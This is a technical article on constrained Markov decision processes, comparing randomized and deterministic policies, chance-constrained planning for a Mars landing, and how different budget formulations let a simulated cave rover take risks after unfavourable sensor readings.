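If the limit on downtime were 20%, the operator could always run the machine fast and still have 3.3 percentage points to spare. The critical λ would be zero, and the key inequality would no longer show how much of the budget an optimal policy uses. Luo and Pappas found in simulations that constant transmission brought little or no benefit over sending fewer, better-timed updates, so a generous transmission limit could also go partly unused. An optimal policy can also leave part of the budget unused when several policies are equally good without the limit and only some of them break it.

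A limit can also be impossible to meet. Suppose running the machine slowly caused a failure with probability 0.02. Downtime could then never average less than about 2%, so no policy could meet a limit of 1%. Beutler and Ross show that randomizing or using memory cannot help in such a case, because some deterministic policy has the lowest achievable average downtime.

In the remaining case, the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, so every permitted policy uses the whole budget. With finitely many actions, a finite λ can still enforce the limit. For the two-speed machine, any λ above 4 makes "always slow" the best policy, and that policy meets a limit of zero downtime. With a continuous range of actions, the critical λ can be infinite.

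Suppose the operator sets a dial to any value v between 0 and 1, and the machine earns 1 + v and fails with probability 0.2v². Near zero, a small turn of the dial adds much more reward than risk. For any finite λ, some small turn therefore adds more reward than the penalty removes, so no finite λ brings downtime to zero. The reward gained per unit of budget rises as the budget shrinks, from about 220 at a budget of one step in 10,000 to about 2,200 at one step in a million. With a budget of zero, the best policy here is obviously to leave the dial at 0, but Beutler and Ross could give no general way to find the best policy when the critical λ is infinite. They also left open whether a more complex policy might then earn more than the best deterministic one.

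### Why a probability of 5/9 takes up 60% of the time

The best policy for the two-speed machine lies between "always slow" and "always fast". The operator chooses fast running in 5/9 of decisions (55.6%), but the policy's long-run averages combine those of "always fast" and "always slow" with weights of 60% and 40%.

The difference arises because the operator makes decisions only when the machine is up, and fast running leads to repairs. On average, five of every nine decisions are fast. These five lead to one repair, so they take up six steps, while the four slow decisions take up four. "Always fast" therefore accounts for six steps in ten, and downtime is 0.6 × 16.7% = 10%.

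Luo and Pappas calculate the share of the costlier policy as the distance from the lower cost to the limit, divided by the distance between the two costs. For the machine, this gives 0.1/0.167 = 0.6. An operator who mistakenly used that share as the probability of choosing the costlier policy at each decision would cause 10.7% downtime, which exceeds the limit. Beutler and Ross warn of this error in a footnote, explaining that tossing a coin at every step does not, in general, produce the same weighted average of the two policies' long-run behaviour.

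They also warn in their footnote that mixing two policies with equal average scores at every step can lower the average. Suppose a robot goes from its base to workshop A or B, spends one step there and returns to base. Work earns 2, and a step at the base earns nothing. One policy always goes to A and works there, but would stay idle in B. The other always goes to B and works there, but would stay idle in A. Each averages 1 per step. If a fair coin picks between the policies at every step, the robot is idle on half of its workshop visits, and the average falls to 0.5. This happens because each policy makes a poor choice in a state that it never visits alone but the mixture does. Beutler and Ross avoid this problem because both of their policies satisfy the dynamic programming equation, which requires a best action in every state.

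### Three ways to carry out the mixture

The operator can toss a coin at every decision, toss once at the start, or follow a fixed rotation. All three methods average earnings of 1.4 per step and 10% downtime, but individual runs can differ greatly.

| Method | What the operator does | Average downtime | Downtime in a single long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toss at every decision | Runs the machine fast with probability 5/9 | 10% | 10% |
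| One toss at the start | Chooses "always fast" with probability 0.6 and "always slow" otherwise | 10% | 16.7% in 60% of runs, 0% in 40% |
| A fixed rotation | Repeats five fast decisions and four slow ones | 10% | 10% |

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) defines a mixture by the single toss at the start. This preserves every expected value, but here most runs exceed the limit. *Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* (1989) studies the stricter requirement that the average cost within a run stay below the limit with probability one. The single toss violates this requirement, but the other two methods meet it and still earn 1.4, so the stricter requirement does not reduce earnings in this example.

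The fixed rotation is one of the round-robin policies in Ross's 1989 paper, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. It works because the long-run averages depend only on how often the operator uses each action in each state, which Altman and Shwartz prove under fairly general conditions in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (1991). Neither the order of the actions nor anything the operator does in the first thousand steps affects these averages. The rotation makes downtime only slightly more predictable than tossing a coin each time, because most of the variation comes from the machine itself. Over 900 decisions, the machine fails 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4 with the coin and 8.9 with the rotation.

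A rotation can also alternate between whole policies. Under a *time-sharing* policy (Altman and Shwartz, 1993, *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*), the system follows one deterministic policy for a while and switches to another when it reaches a chosen state. In some problems with infinitely many states, an optimal time-sharing policy is easy to compute although no optimal stationary policy is available.

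Tossing a coin at every decision requires the right bias. *Implementation Issues for Markov Decision Processes* points out that finding this bias means solving a highly nonlinear equation, which an operator may be unable to write down without the system's exact probabilities. For example, if fast running caused a failure with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2, a coin with a bias of 5/9 would lead to 12.2% downtime. The rotation in the table would have the same problem.

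A *steering* policy avoids it by tracking the average cost so far. The operator runs the machine fast while its downtime to date is below 10%, and slowly while it is above. *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition* analyses policies that alternate in this way and applies them to the problems of Beutler and Ross. The operator does not need to know the failure probability, but takes more risk after a long stretch without failures, running the machine fast until downtime has climbed back to 10%.

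Rotation and steering both need repeated decisions, so neither can replace the coin when there is only one decision. The agent that chose once between a safe and a risky action could not take the risk every fourth time.

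## A Mars landing with a limit on the probability of failure

A spacecraft lands only once, so its operators can't alternate between safe and risky landings to meet a limit on average, but they do limit the probability of failure. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, describe this practice and propose an algorithm that could manage such risks on board. In one simulated landing, the algorithm takes less than a sixth of the allowed risk because it returns only deterministic policies.

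### Three corrections and a drive

The simulated spacecraft can move its predicted landing point three times: by up to 3 km as it enters the atmosphere, by up to 20 m during its powered descent, and by up to 6 m just before touchdown to avoid hazards. After each correction, a random error shifts the predicted point. Three standard deviations of this error are 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively.

The terrain is East Margaritifer, a site on Mars that an orbiting camera has photographed in detail. Ono and colleagues divide a square of 2 km by 2 km into one-metre cells, which gives four million states at each stage. Landing on a rock or a steep slope counts as failure. They also place nine science targets on the map, labelled A to I, and require the rover to visit a certain number of them after landing. They minimize the expected length of the drive while keeping the probability of failure below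 a limit Δ.

### From the probability of any failure to a sum

A limit on the probability of any failure (a joint chance constraint) doesn't fit directly into dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and adds up rewards and costs, because the probability of at least one failure is not a sum over steps. Ono and colleagues replace it with one by using Boole's inequality:

Pr(failure at step 1 or 2 or … or N) ≤ Pr(failure at step 1) + … + Pr(failure at step N).

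The right-hand side is the expected number of steps at which the system is in a failed state. This is an ordinary expected cost, so limiting it to Δ turns the problem into a CMDP. Any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one.

The new limit is slightly too strict because the sum counts runs with two failures twice. For example, if each of two steps has an independent 0.5% chance of failure, the sum is 1%, but the probability of at least one failure is 0.9975%. For independent failures, the difference is of the order of Δ², but it can be much larger if a vehicle stays in a forbidden area for several steps.

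As in Beutler and Ross's method, the algorithm then assigns a penalty λ to each failure and finds the best policy by dynamic programming. It keeps two values of λ, a lower one whose policy exceeds the limit and a higher one whose policy respects it, and narrows the interval between them with Brent's method, a standard root-finding procedure. Over 40 landings with randomly placed science targets and a limit of 0.1%, this took 16 rounds and about three minutes on average. Ono and colleagues return only the policy that respects the limit, whereas Beutler and Ross would mix the policies at the two ends of the interval.

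### A jump between two landing sites

| Allowed risk | λ | Planned risk | Published expected drive | Nearest science target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | D |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 m | E |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | E |

With a 1% limit on the probability of failure, the best policy aims for a point near target D. With a 0.1% limit, it aims near E, where the drive is longer but there are fewer obstacles. Tightening the limit to 0.01% hardly moves the landing point. The probability of failure is close to the limit under the 1% and 0.01% policies, but 84% below it under the 0.1% policy.

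No value of λ gives a planned risk of exactly 0.1%, because the best landing site changes from D to E when λ reaches about 800. The planned risk then drops abruptly from above 0.1% to well below it. The downtime of the two-speed machine jumped in the same way.

Across the table, a hundredfold increase in allowed risk shortens the drive by less than 8 m. Other resources can have a larger effect. For a lunar landing with a 10% risk limit, Ono and colleagues found that extending the allowed flight time from 10 to 100 days cut the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m. The slower trajectory arrives at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where the spacecraft might land.

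### What a coin toss would save

The published figures are enough to estimate what a randomized policy would do under the 0.1% limit, although Ono and colleagues don't make this calculation. Suppose the spacecraft follows the first policy in the table with probability w and the second otherwise. The total risk reaches the limit when

w = (0.1 − 0.016) / (0.990 − 0.016) ≈ 0.086.

The spacecraft would then aim near D in 8.6% of missions and near E in the rest. The published drive lengths differ by 7.01 m, so the toss would shorten the expected drive by 0.086 × 7.01 ≈ 0.60 m. It would also raise the probability of failure about sixfold, from 1 in 6,250 to 1 in 1,000.

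This estimate agrees with a bound in the paper. Ono and colleagues prove that the drive under their policy exceeds the shortest possible expected drive by at most λ times the unused risk. Here the bound is 801 × 0.00084, or 0.673 m.

The true saving is probably closer to this bound than 0.60 m is, because the published 644.82 m does not seem to be the policy's own expected drive. If it were, this policy would score better at λ = 910.5 than the one the search chose there. The figure instead fits the algorithm's lower bound on the drive, which is 0.673 m below the policy's own value. The policy's own drive would then be about 645.49 m, and the toss would save about 0.66 m. The randomized policy would be within about a centimetre of the lower bound, so no other policy could do much better.

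A planner that treats the 0.1% limit as risk it is free to use has to accept this exchange, because the previous section's proof shows that an optimal policy uses all the risk it is allowed whenever more risk would improve the result. Most mission managers would presumably refuse to save 66 cm of driving by making a failed landing six times as likely. They might also object that whenever the toss selected D, the spacecraft would begin its descent with a 0.99% risk of failure, almost ten times the limit.

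### How much of the allowed risk a planner really uses

A second experiment compares the planned risk with the failures that actually occur. A vehicle crosses a grid of 100 by 100 cells in up to 50 steps, while random disturbances may push it into obstacles. In one illustration, the planned route goes through a narrow gap when 10% risk is allowed, through a wider gap at 1% and 0.1%, and along a longer path at 0.01%. On another map with five obstacles, Ono and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each of three limits:

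| Allowed risk | Planned risk | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% |
| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% |

The difference between the first two columns comes from jumps like the one on Mars and from stopping the search early. The difference between the last two comes from Boole's inequality and sampling error. Sampling error matters in the top row, where 0.06% is only six failures. A more exact method would use up all this slack, since none of it comes from a preference for caution.

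### Risk as a resource to allocate

Ono had earlier explicitly proposed taking risk where it brings the most benefit. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly but accepts at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Passing close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so the driver finishes faster by going close at corners and staying well clear on the straights than by keeping the same distance all the way round. Ono and Williams call this *risk allocation*.

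Their algorithm first gives each time step an equal share of the allowed risk. It converts each share into a safety margin, a minimum distance from the obstacles, and plans the best path outside the margins. At steps where the path doesn't touch a margin, some of the allotted risk is unused. The algorithm takes back part of this unused risk, divides it among the steps where the path touches a margin, and plans again. Each new plan is at least as good as the last, but the process may stop before reaching the best allocation.

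Ono and Williams tested risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle that maps the sea floor and sees more detail the lower it travels. The vehicle was allowed at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. An older method with very wide margins kept the risk below 0.001% but planned an average height of 99.3 m. Risk allocation lowered the average height to 55.2 m with a risk of 3.7%, and concentrated the risk at critical points such as the top of an underwater mountain. A third method, which planned with a sample of 20 possible disturbances, lowered it to 51.1 m, but its actual risk was 8.5%, which exceeded the limit.

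Ono and Williams describe the task as a "resource allocation problem" in a companion paper, *Iterative Risk Allocation*. They prove that allowing more risk at any step never makes the best plan worse. They also prove that the objective is a convex function of the risk allocation for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, a convex objective and a total allowed risk of at most 50%.

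Convexity makes randomization unnecessary in that setting. Averaging the control inputs of two plans with different risk allocations gives a single plan that stays within the average of the two allocations and performs at least as well as choosing between the plans by coin toss. For example, a car on an open road can steer halfway between two paths. But on Mars, the point halfway between two good landing sites may be covered in boulders, so the planner has to choose one of the sites.

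### Exact limits and deliberate failure

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) avoids Boole's inequality by adding one binary variable to the state. The variable starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set. Its expected value at the end is exactly the probability that the whole run was safe. This has the same effect as the absorbing error state of Geibel and Wysotzki, except that the system can keep operating after a failure.

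They prove that some optimal policy makes a single random choice, at the start, between at most two deterministic policies that depend on the time, the current state and the new variable. Their algorithm searches for λ much as Ono and colleagues do, but then mixes the policies at the two ends of the interval, using the same formula as the 8.6% calculation above. The lower bound from the search equals the true optimum if mixing is allowed, but otherwise a *duality gap* can remain between the two, as it seems to in the Mars landing. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) also finds that two deterministic policies are enough for problems of reaching a goal under a constraint in a system that runs forever.

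Counting failed steps can favour the more dangerous policy. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies over three steps. One has a 10% chance of failing at the first step and then staying in the unsafe area to the end, so its expected number of failed steps is 0.3. The other has a 20% chance of failing, but only at the last step, so its expected number is 0.2. If the two perform equally well otherwise, a planner that uses Boole's inequality selects the second at every positive λ, although it is twice as likely to fail.

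The loss in performance is greatest when the permitted risk is large. For a vehicle that had to stay safe with a probability of only 10%, Ono and colleagues' method gave a total cost of 4,113, compared with 1,522 for the exact method. On a different map, with a required probability of 90%, the costs were 7,580 and 7,260.

The exact method does better partly because of how it behaves after a failure. Once the vehicle has entered the forbidden area, staying longer doesn't increase the probability of failure, so the optimal policy drives straight through. A policy that counts failed steps would leave as quickly as possible. In a simulated fishery, the stock had to stay above a critical level throughout with a probability of at least 75%. The exact policy fished harder whenever the stock was already in serious danger and caught 130.1 units on average, compared with 121.7 for the policy with repeated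 penalties. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications, since an optimal policy may fail deliberately when staying safe would greatly reduce performance. They consider this kind of limit suitable mainly for tasks that restart after each run, repeat many times, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken.

A follow-up paper, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026), isolates the problem in a simple example. An agent can either do nothing, which has no cost and always fails, or make an attempt, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the probability of success must be at least 25%, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin and make the attempt half the time. Randomizing serves only to lower the expected cost, which it does by reducing the probability of success from 50% to the required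 25%.

They propose to count only the costs of safe runs. Always making the attempt is then optimal too, and it succeeds half the time. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its destination safely with a probability of at least 60%. Under the usual objective, the robot sometimes gave up to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the new objective, the average energy use of its successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7. However, the new objective allows failed runs to have very high costs, and the planner may also ignore the safe runs with the highest costs if the others are enough to meet the limit.

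The same accounting problem may affect the Mars landing. Ono and colleagues report that obstacles on their terrain map have a cost of λ and form flat areas, which suggests that a crashed rover counts as driving zero metres. If so, much of the apparent reduction in driving at higher risk comes from counting more crashed rovers as zero. The average drive after a successful landing would be about 644.2 m under the 1% limit and 645.6 m under the 0.1% limit, a difference of 1.4 m instead of 7.7 m. The coin toss would then shorten a successful rover's average drive by little more than 10 cm.

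### The case against the coin, and its price

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues for deterministic policies because they are predictable, easy to implement and helpful when several agents must coordinate. He illustrates the problem with randomized policies using a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, also look for a deterministic policy, for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. Random faults delay the rover, and a delay in a dark crater can make it miss the sunlight it needs to recharge. The policy determines whether the rover continues to the next site of interest or retreats to safety, under a limit on the probability of losing the mission.

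The loss from forbidding randomization varies greatly. For the single decision with a 1% budget, the expected reward fell from 3.25 to 1. For the Mars landing with a 0.1% limit, the expected drive increases by at most 0.673 m, and the increase may be smaller because the search can miss good deterministic policies. Suppose a more careful approach to D had a risk of 0.08% and an expected drive of 645.2 m. It would meet the limit and improve on the 645.49 m of the policy near E. But a mixture of the two policies the search found would have a shorter expected drive at the same risk. At every λ, at least one of those two would therefore score better than the careful approach, so the search would never return it.

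Ono and colleagues checked how often this happens in a simpler landing with only the first correction, where a computer could try all four million aiming points. In 100 trials with randomly placed science targets and a 0.1% limit on the probability of failure, their algorithm found the best deterministic policy 24 times. In the other 76 trials, its policy fell short of the best one, but always by an amount within the bound.

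Finding the best deterministic policy is hard because such a policy must take each risk in full or not at all. Suppose a rover can visit any of three sites. The first is worth 7 and adds 0.6% to its total risk, and the other two are worth 5 and add 0.5% each. The total may not exceed 1%. A randomized policy can always visit the first site, which offers the most value for its risk, and use the remaining 0.4% to visit the second with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 11. The best deterministic policy skips the first site and visits the other two, for a value of 10. With hundreds of sites, finding the best deterministic policy may require comparing an enormous number of combinations.

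*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard, because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case. Linear programming, however, finds the best randomized policy efficiently.

McMahan shows that a planner can still get close to the best deterministic policy in a reasonable time. His algorithm reverses the problem and looks for the lowest-cost deterministic policy that earns a given reward. At each step, it chooses an action and sets how much reward the policy must still earn from each possible next state. It rounds these amounts to keep the number of possibilities manageable. For a limit on expected cost over a finite number of steps, the algorithm meets the limit and comes as close to the best reward as the designer wants, in time that grows polynomially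 with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

This result does not extend to general chance constraints, where McMahan notes that even approximation is provably hard. The difficulty arises when many small costs add up and the limit applies to the probability that their total exceeds a threshold. For a single crash, the yes/no variable of Schmid and colleagues turns the limit on probability back into a limit on expected cost, so the Mars landing is one of the easier problems.

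Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study the harder class when the transition probabilities are also unknown. They assume that a planner can solve the deterministic problem, and ask how much data it needs to find a policy that meets the limit and does nearly as well as the best policy that stays a safety margin ρ below the limit. Part of the data requirement grows with 1/ρ², and they prove that no method can avoid this. Halving the margin therefore quadruples that part, so using the last bit of the allowed risk safely takes the most data.

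## A cave rover that knowingly exceeds its damage limit

A coin toss can leave a lander facing far more risk than its limit allows. An observation during a run can leave an agent in a similar position by raising its estimate of the risk. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best plan under a damage limit has a cave rover carry on after such an observation, even though an alternative within the limit exists. The paper calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

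### One reading at the mouth of a tunnel

A rover has to drive through a cave. The floor of tunnel A is rocky with probability 50%, and driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to the wheels. A sensor with 80% accuracy indicates whether the tunnel is rocky. The limit on expected total damage is 5 units.

Because the rover cannot observe the true state, its problem is *partially observable*. The rover keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every reading. If the sensor shows rocks, the probability of rocks rises to 80% and the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8. If the sensor shows a clear floor, the probability falls to 20% and the expected damage falls to 2. The two readings are equally likely.

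In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues solve, the rover can also take tunnel B at the outset, which earns 10 and always does 5 units of damage. Driving through tunnel A earns 12. If the rover goes to tunnel A and enters it whatever the sensor shows, its expected damage is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, exactly the limit, so this plan is allowed, and it is the best one. But in half of all runs, the rover enters the tunnel even though the sensor reading puts the expected damage at 8 units and an action within the limit is still available.

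The same numbers could describe a probability of catastrophe. If the probability of losing the rover were limited to 5%, the best plan would be to go ahead half the time, at a risk of 8%.

The plan is deterministic, so banning randomized policies would not prevent it. The randomness comes from the sensor reading, so the plan uses the whole budget without needing a coin flip. Ho and colleagues stress that the problem's formulation, rather than any particular algorithm, causes this behaviour.

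### Why the best plan changes halfway

The limit applies to the average over both readings. The rover's expected damage is 3 units below the limit after a clear reading, which offsets the 3 units of excess after a rocky one. The planner therefore can't decide what to do after each reading separately. If tunnel A's expected damage after a clear reading were 4 instead of 2, the average would be 6, and the rover could no longer enter after every rocky reading, even though nothing about the rocky case had changed.

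In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. Dynamic programming relies on this property, called *Bellman's principle of optimality*. Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that a constrained problem's only optimal policy can violate the principle. In his example, described earlier with the long-running machine, an unlucky branch uses up part of the limit and leaves less for the other branch. In the cave, a lucky branch leaves part of the limit unused, so the unlucky branch can use more.

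A formula from Chong and colleagues covers both cases. They derive it for long-run averages, but the same arithmetic works for totals. Suppose a plan reaches some point with probability p, and the expected cost in all other branches is c. With an overall limit of d, the plan is optimal at that point for the adjusted limit

(d − (1 − p) × c) / p.

In Haviv's example, this gives the 5% mentioned earlier. For the rover after a rocky reading, it gives (5 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 8.

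The adjustment grows as the branch becomes less likely. If only one reading in ten showed rocks and the other numbers stayed the same, the adjusted limit after such a reading would be 32, more than three times the damage that the rocks can do, so the rover would in effect have no limit there. Chong and colleagues warn that the adjustment may relax the constraint unreasonably in states that the agent is unlikely to reach. This is awkward when the limit is on catastrophic risk, because the designer may most want it to hold in a rare emergency.

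Chong and colleagues connect Haviv's objection to *time consistency*, a requirement from finance and economics that decisions should not depend on scenarios already ruled out. The rover's plan violates this requirement. After a rocky reading, the rover is allowed to enter the tunnel only because the reading could have been clear.

This inconsistency causes problems for robots that replan as they go. After a rocky reading, a planner that starts afresh with a limit of 5 would not enter tunnel A. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a rover that replanned in this way averaged 6.12, about half of 12, which suggests that it earned 12 after a clear reading and nothing after a rocky one. It would have done better to take tunnel B from the start and earn 10. Going to tunnel A is the best first step only if the rover will later carry out its original plan.

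### A limit that applies again after every observation

Ho and colleagues propose to apply the limit again after every possible history of actions and observations. The expected cost still to come must never exceed what remains of the limit, d(h), which they calculate step by step:

d(h₀) = d,

d(hₜ₊₁) = [d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)] / γ.

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, and C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of action aₜ under the belief bₜ. Dividing the remainder by the discount factor γ converts it to the next step's units, because later costs are discounted more when measured from the start.

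The calculation subtracts expected damage rather than actual damage because the rover may not know whether it hit a rock. A run can therefore exceed the limit through bad luck. A rover that enters tunnel A after a clear reading expects 2 units of damage, which is within the limit, but one time in five it hits rocks and suffers 10. The repeated limit rules out entering when the rover already expects too much damage.

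In the cave, taking the reading causes no damage, so 5 units of allowed damage remain. After a rocky reading, tunnel A has an expected damage of 8, so the rover may not enter it. The rover can either enter tunnel A only after a clear reading, for an average reward of about 6, or take tunnel B at the outset. Tunnel B is now the best choice, and the reward falls from 12 to 10.

Under the repeated limit, some optimal policy is always deterministic, provided that any policy can meet the limit at all. Suppose a permitted policy tosses a coin between two actions after some history h. The two actions lead to different histories, and each of these must stay within its own limit, so neither action can draw on budget that the other leaves unspent. If the limit holds everywhere after action a, then always taking a costs at most

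C(b, a) + γ × [d(h) − C(b, a)] / γ = d(h),

which is also permitted. The same is true of the other action, so the agent can drop the coin and always take the one with the higher reward. Repeating this for every coin toss gives a deterministic policy that earns at least as much.

Under the repeated limit, an optimal policy may also leave budget unused even when more budget would raise its reward. In the single decision with a 1% budget, the agent can never take the risky action, because the remaining limit is negative once a coin has selected that action, so the whole 1% goes unused. The earlier proof of saturation fails here because it relies on mixing that the repeated limit does not allow.

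Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also impose a limit after every reachable history, but its size depends only on the current state, not on the cost accumulated so far. They show that policies without memory can then earn less than the optimum, and that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. When memory is allowed, their algorithm efficiently finds a policy that comes as close as desired to the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen small amount. This policy gives a probability for each action, so this kind of repeated limit does not necessarily eliminate randomization.

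### What the repeated limit costs in tests

Ho and colleagues compared their planner with existing ones on several problems. The table shows the rover's cave and two other problems, Tunnels and RockSample. In Tunnels, three tunnels offer rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and are rocky with probabilities of 80%, 40% and zero. In RockSample, a standard test problem, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. The version in the table has a 5-by-5 grid and seven rocks.

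| Problem | Planner | Runs that break the repeated limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave (limit 5) | Original limit | 51% | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| | Original limit, replanning at every step | 0% | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| | Repeated limit | 0% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Tunnels (limit 1) | Original limit | 50% | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| | Original limit, replanning at every step | 31% | 1.22 | 0.68 |
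| | Repeated limit | 0% | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| RockSample (limit 1) | Original limit | 41% | 11.98 | 1.00 |
| | Original limit, replanning at every step | 18% | 9.64 | 0.99 |
| | Repeated limit | 0% | 11.77 | 0.95 |

The averages come from 1,000 simulated runs, or 100 for the slower replanning method. The cost of 5.19 in the cave is slightly above the limit, but the difference is within sampling error.

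In Tunnels, the planner with the original limit sends the rover into the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after seeing rocks there. With the repeated limit, the rover never enters that tunnel, earns 36% less reward and uses less than half of the limit. In RockSample, the repeated limit reduces the reward by less than 2%, but on a smaller RockSample map with four rocks, the reward falls from 10.43 to 6.52 at almost the same average cost.

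Some of these losses may come from the search algorithm instead of the limit. When Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to matter, their planner earned 14.9 on the map with seven rocks after 300 seconds, while an ordinary planner without a cost limit earned 23.9. Their planner is also not guaranteed to ever finish.

Replanning at every step usually reduces the number of violations, but it doesn't replace the repeated limit, because each new plan still averages over future readings. On the smaller RockSample map, though, replanning increased the share of runs with a violation from 51% to 78% and cut the reward from 10.43 to 1.68.

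### The case for averaging over branches

The original limit does what the designer asked for, and Ho and colleagues accept that the rover's plan is mathematically correct. Suppose a company operates 100 such rovers. Under the original limit, the rovers earn a total reward of 1,200 and suffer an expected 500 units of damage. Under the repeated limit, they earn 1,000 with the same expected damage. If the limit represents a repair budget, using the repeated limit loses the company 200 units of reward without reducing its expected repair costs.

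Under the repeated limit, more information can also reduce the reward the rover can earn. Without a sensor, the rover would enter tunnel A with an expected damage of 5, which the repeated limit permits, and earn 12. With a sensor, it may not enter after a rocky reading, so it can earn at most 10. The expected damage is 5 in both cases. Under the original limit, a sensor can never reduce the best achievable reward, because the rover can ignore it.

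These arguments are weaker when the harm falls on someone who can't spread it across runs. A passenger who has just learned that the risk is 8% gains nothing from the 2% that another passenger faced. But before the reading, both faced a 5% risk and might have agreed to the plan. The choice between the two limits depends on whether the designer owes people an acceptable risk as judged before the reading or after it. An operator who wants no one to knowingly face more than a 5% risk needs the repeated limit, because a limit on the average allows higher risks after some readings.

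### Limits on every run

Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to the long-run average within each run. Taken literally, this would make his own example impossible to solve, because runs in the bad branch exceed the limit whatever the operator does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the decision maker controls. Ho and colleagues consider limits on every run too strict for a rover that cannot see the true state.

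McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a limit that the agent's accumulated cost may not exceed at any moment in any run. Their example is a car's fuel, since a car must have enough fuel at every moment, not just on average. They show that deterministic policies are again sufficient if the agent keeps track of its accumulated cost. Every action that a randomized policy might draw must be safe by itself, so the agent can take the best of them. In *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006), Piunovskiy had already treated a similar limit on discounted losses by rewriting the problem as an ordinary MDP.

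The rover can earn 12 by entering tunnel A after any reading, if its damage limit is high enough. A limit on the average must be at least 5, the repeated limit at least 8, and a limit on every run at least 10. The limit on every run must be that high because the tunnel may turn out to be rocky even after a clear reading. With a limit of 9.9 on every run, the rover would take tunnel B and earn 10. McMahan and Zhu prove that, in general, a tiny change in the budget or in a cost can change the best reward dramatically.

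The jumps rule out linear programming, and the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. That case amounts to packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, much like choosing which risky sites a rover should visit. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. But McMahan and Zhu provide efficient algorithms for designers who can tolerate a slight overrun, as long as no single cost is too large.

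### Keeping track of the remaining budget

An agent that must stay within its remaining budget needs to track how much it has used. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this with a small example. An agent reaches the same state through an action that uses either none of the budget or 1 unit, and can then take a risky action that uses 1 more. With a budget of 1, it can take the risky action only if the first action used nothing, so no rule that depends only on the current state is right in both cases. The usual solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. Lu and Yi prove that the probability of later exceeding the budget then depends only on the state, the remaining budget and the time, so the agent can forget the rest of its history.

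Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) show in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that exact tracking, which subtracts each cost from the budget, works when nothing is random but can fail otherwise. Suppose 5 units remain, and an action with zero cost leads with equal probability to one of two places. The minimum cost of continuing is 8 units from the first place and 0 from the second. The average is 4, which is within the budget, but exact tracking leaves 5 units in both places, which is too little in the first.

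Their *soft* budget gives each place what its cheapest continuation costs, plus the unit that is left over on average. The agent then has 9 units in the first place and 1 in the second, which still averages 5. With discounting, the rule for moving from state s to s′ with action a is

new budget = V(s′) + [old budget − Q(s, a)] / γ,

where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost achievable from s′, and Q(s, a) is the lowest achievable after taking action a in s. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that takes only affordable actions under this rule never runs out of options and satisfies the original limit on expected cost.

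Under the soft budget, low costs in lucky outcomes can offset costs that the agent can't avoid in unlucky ones, but they offset little of what it could avoid. After a rocky reading in the cave, the rover has an alternative that causes at most 5 damage. Its soft budget would then be at most 7.5, so it could not enter tunnel A, where the expected damage is 8. The rule can also exclude some policies that the original limit allows. In a small grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the optimum, this left the reward slightly below it, and the gap disappeared as movements became more predictable.

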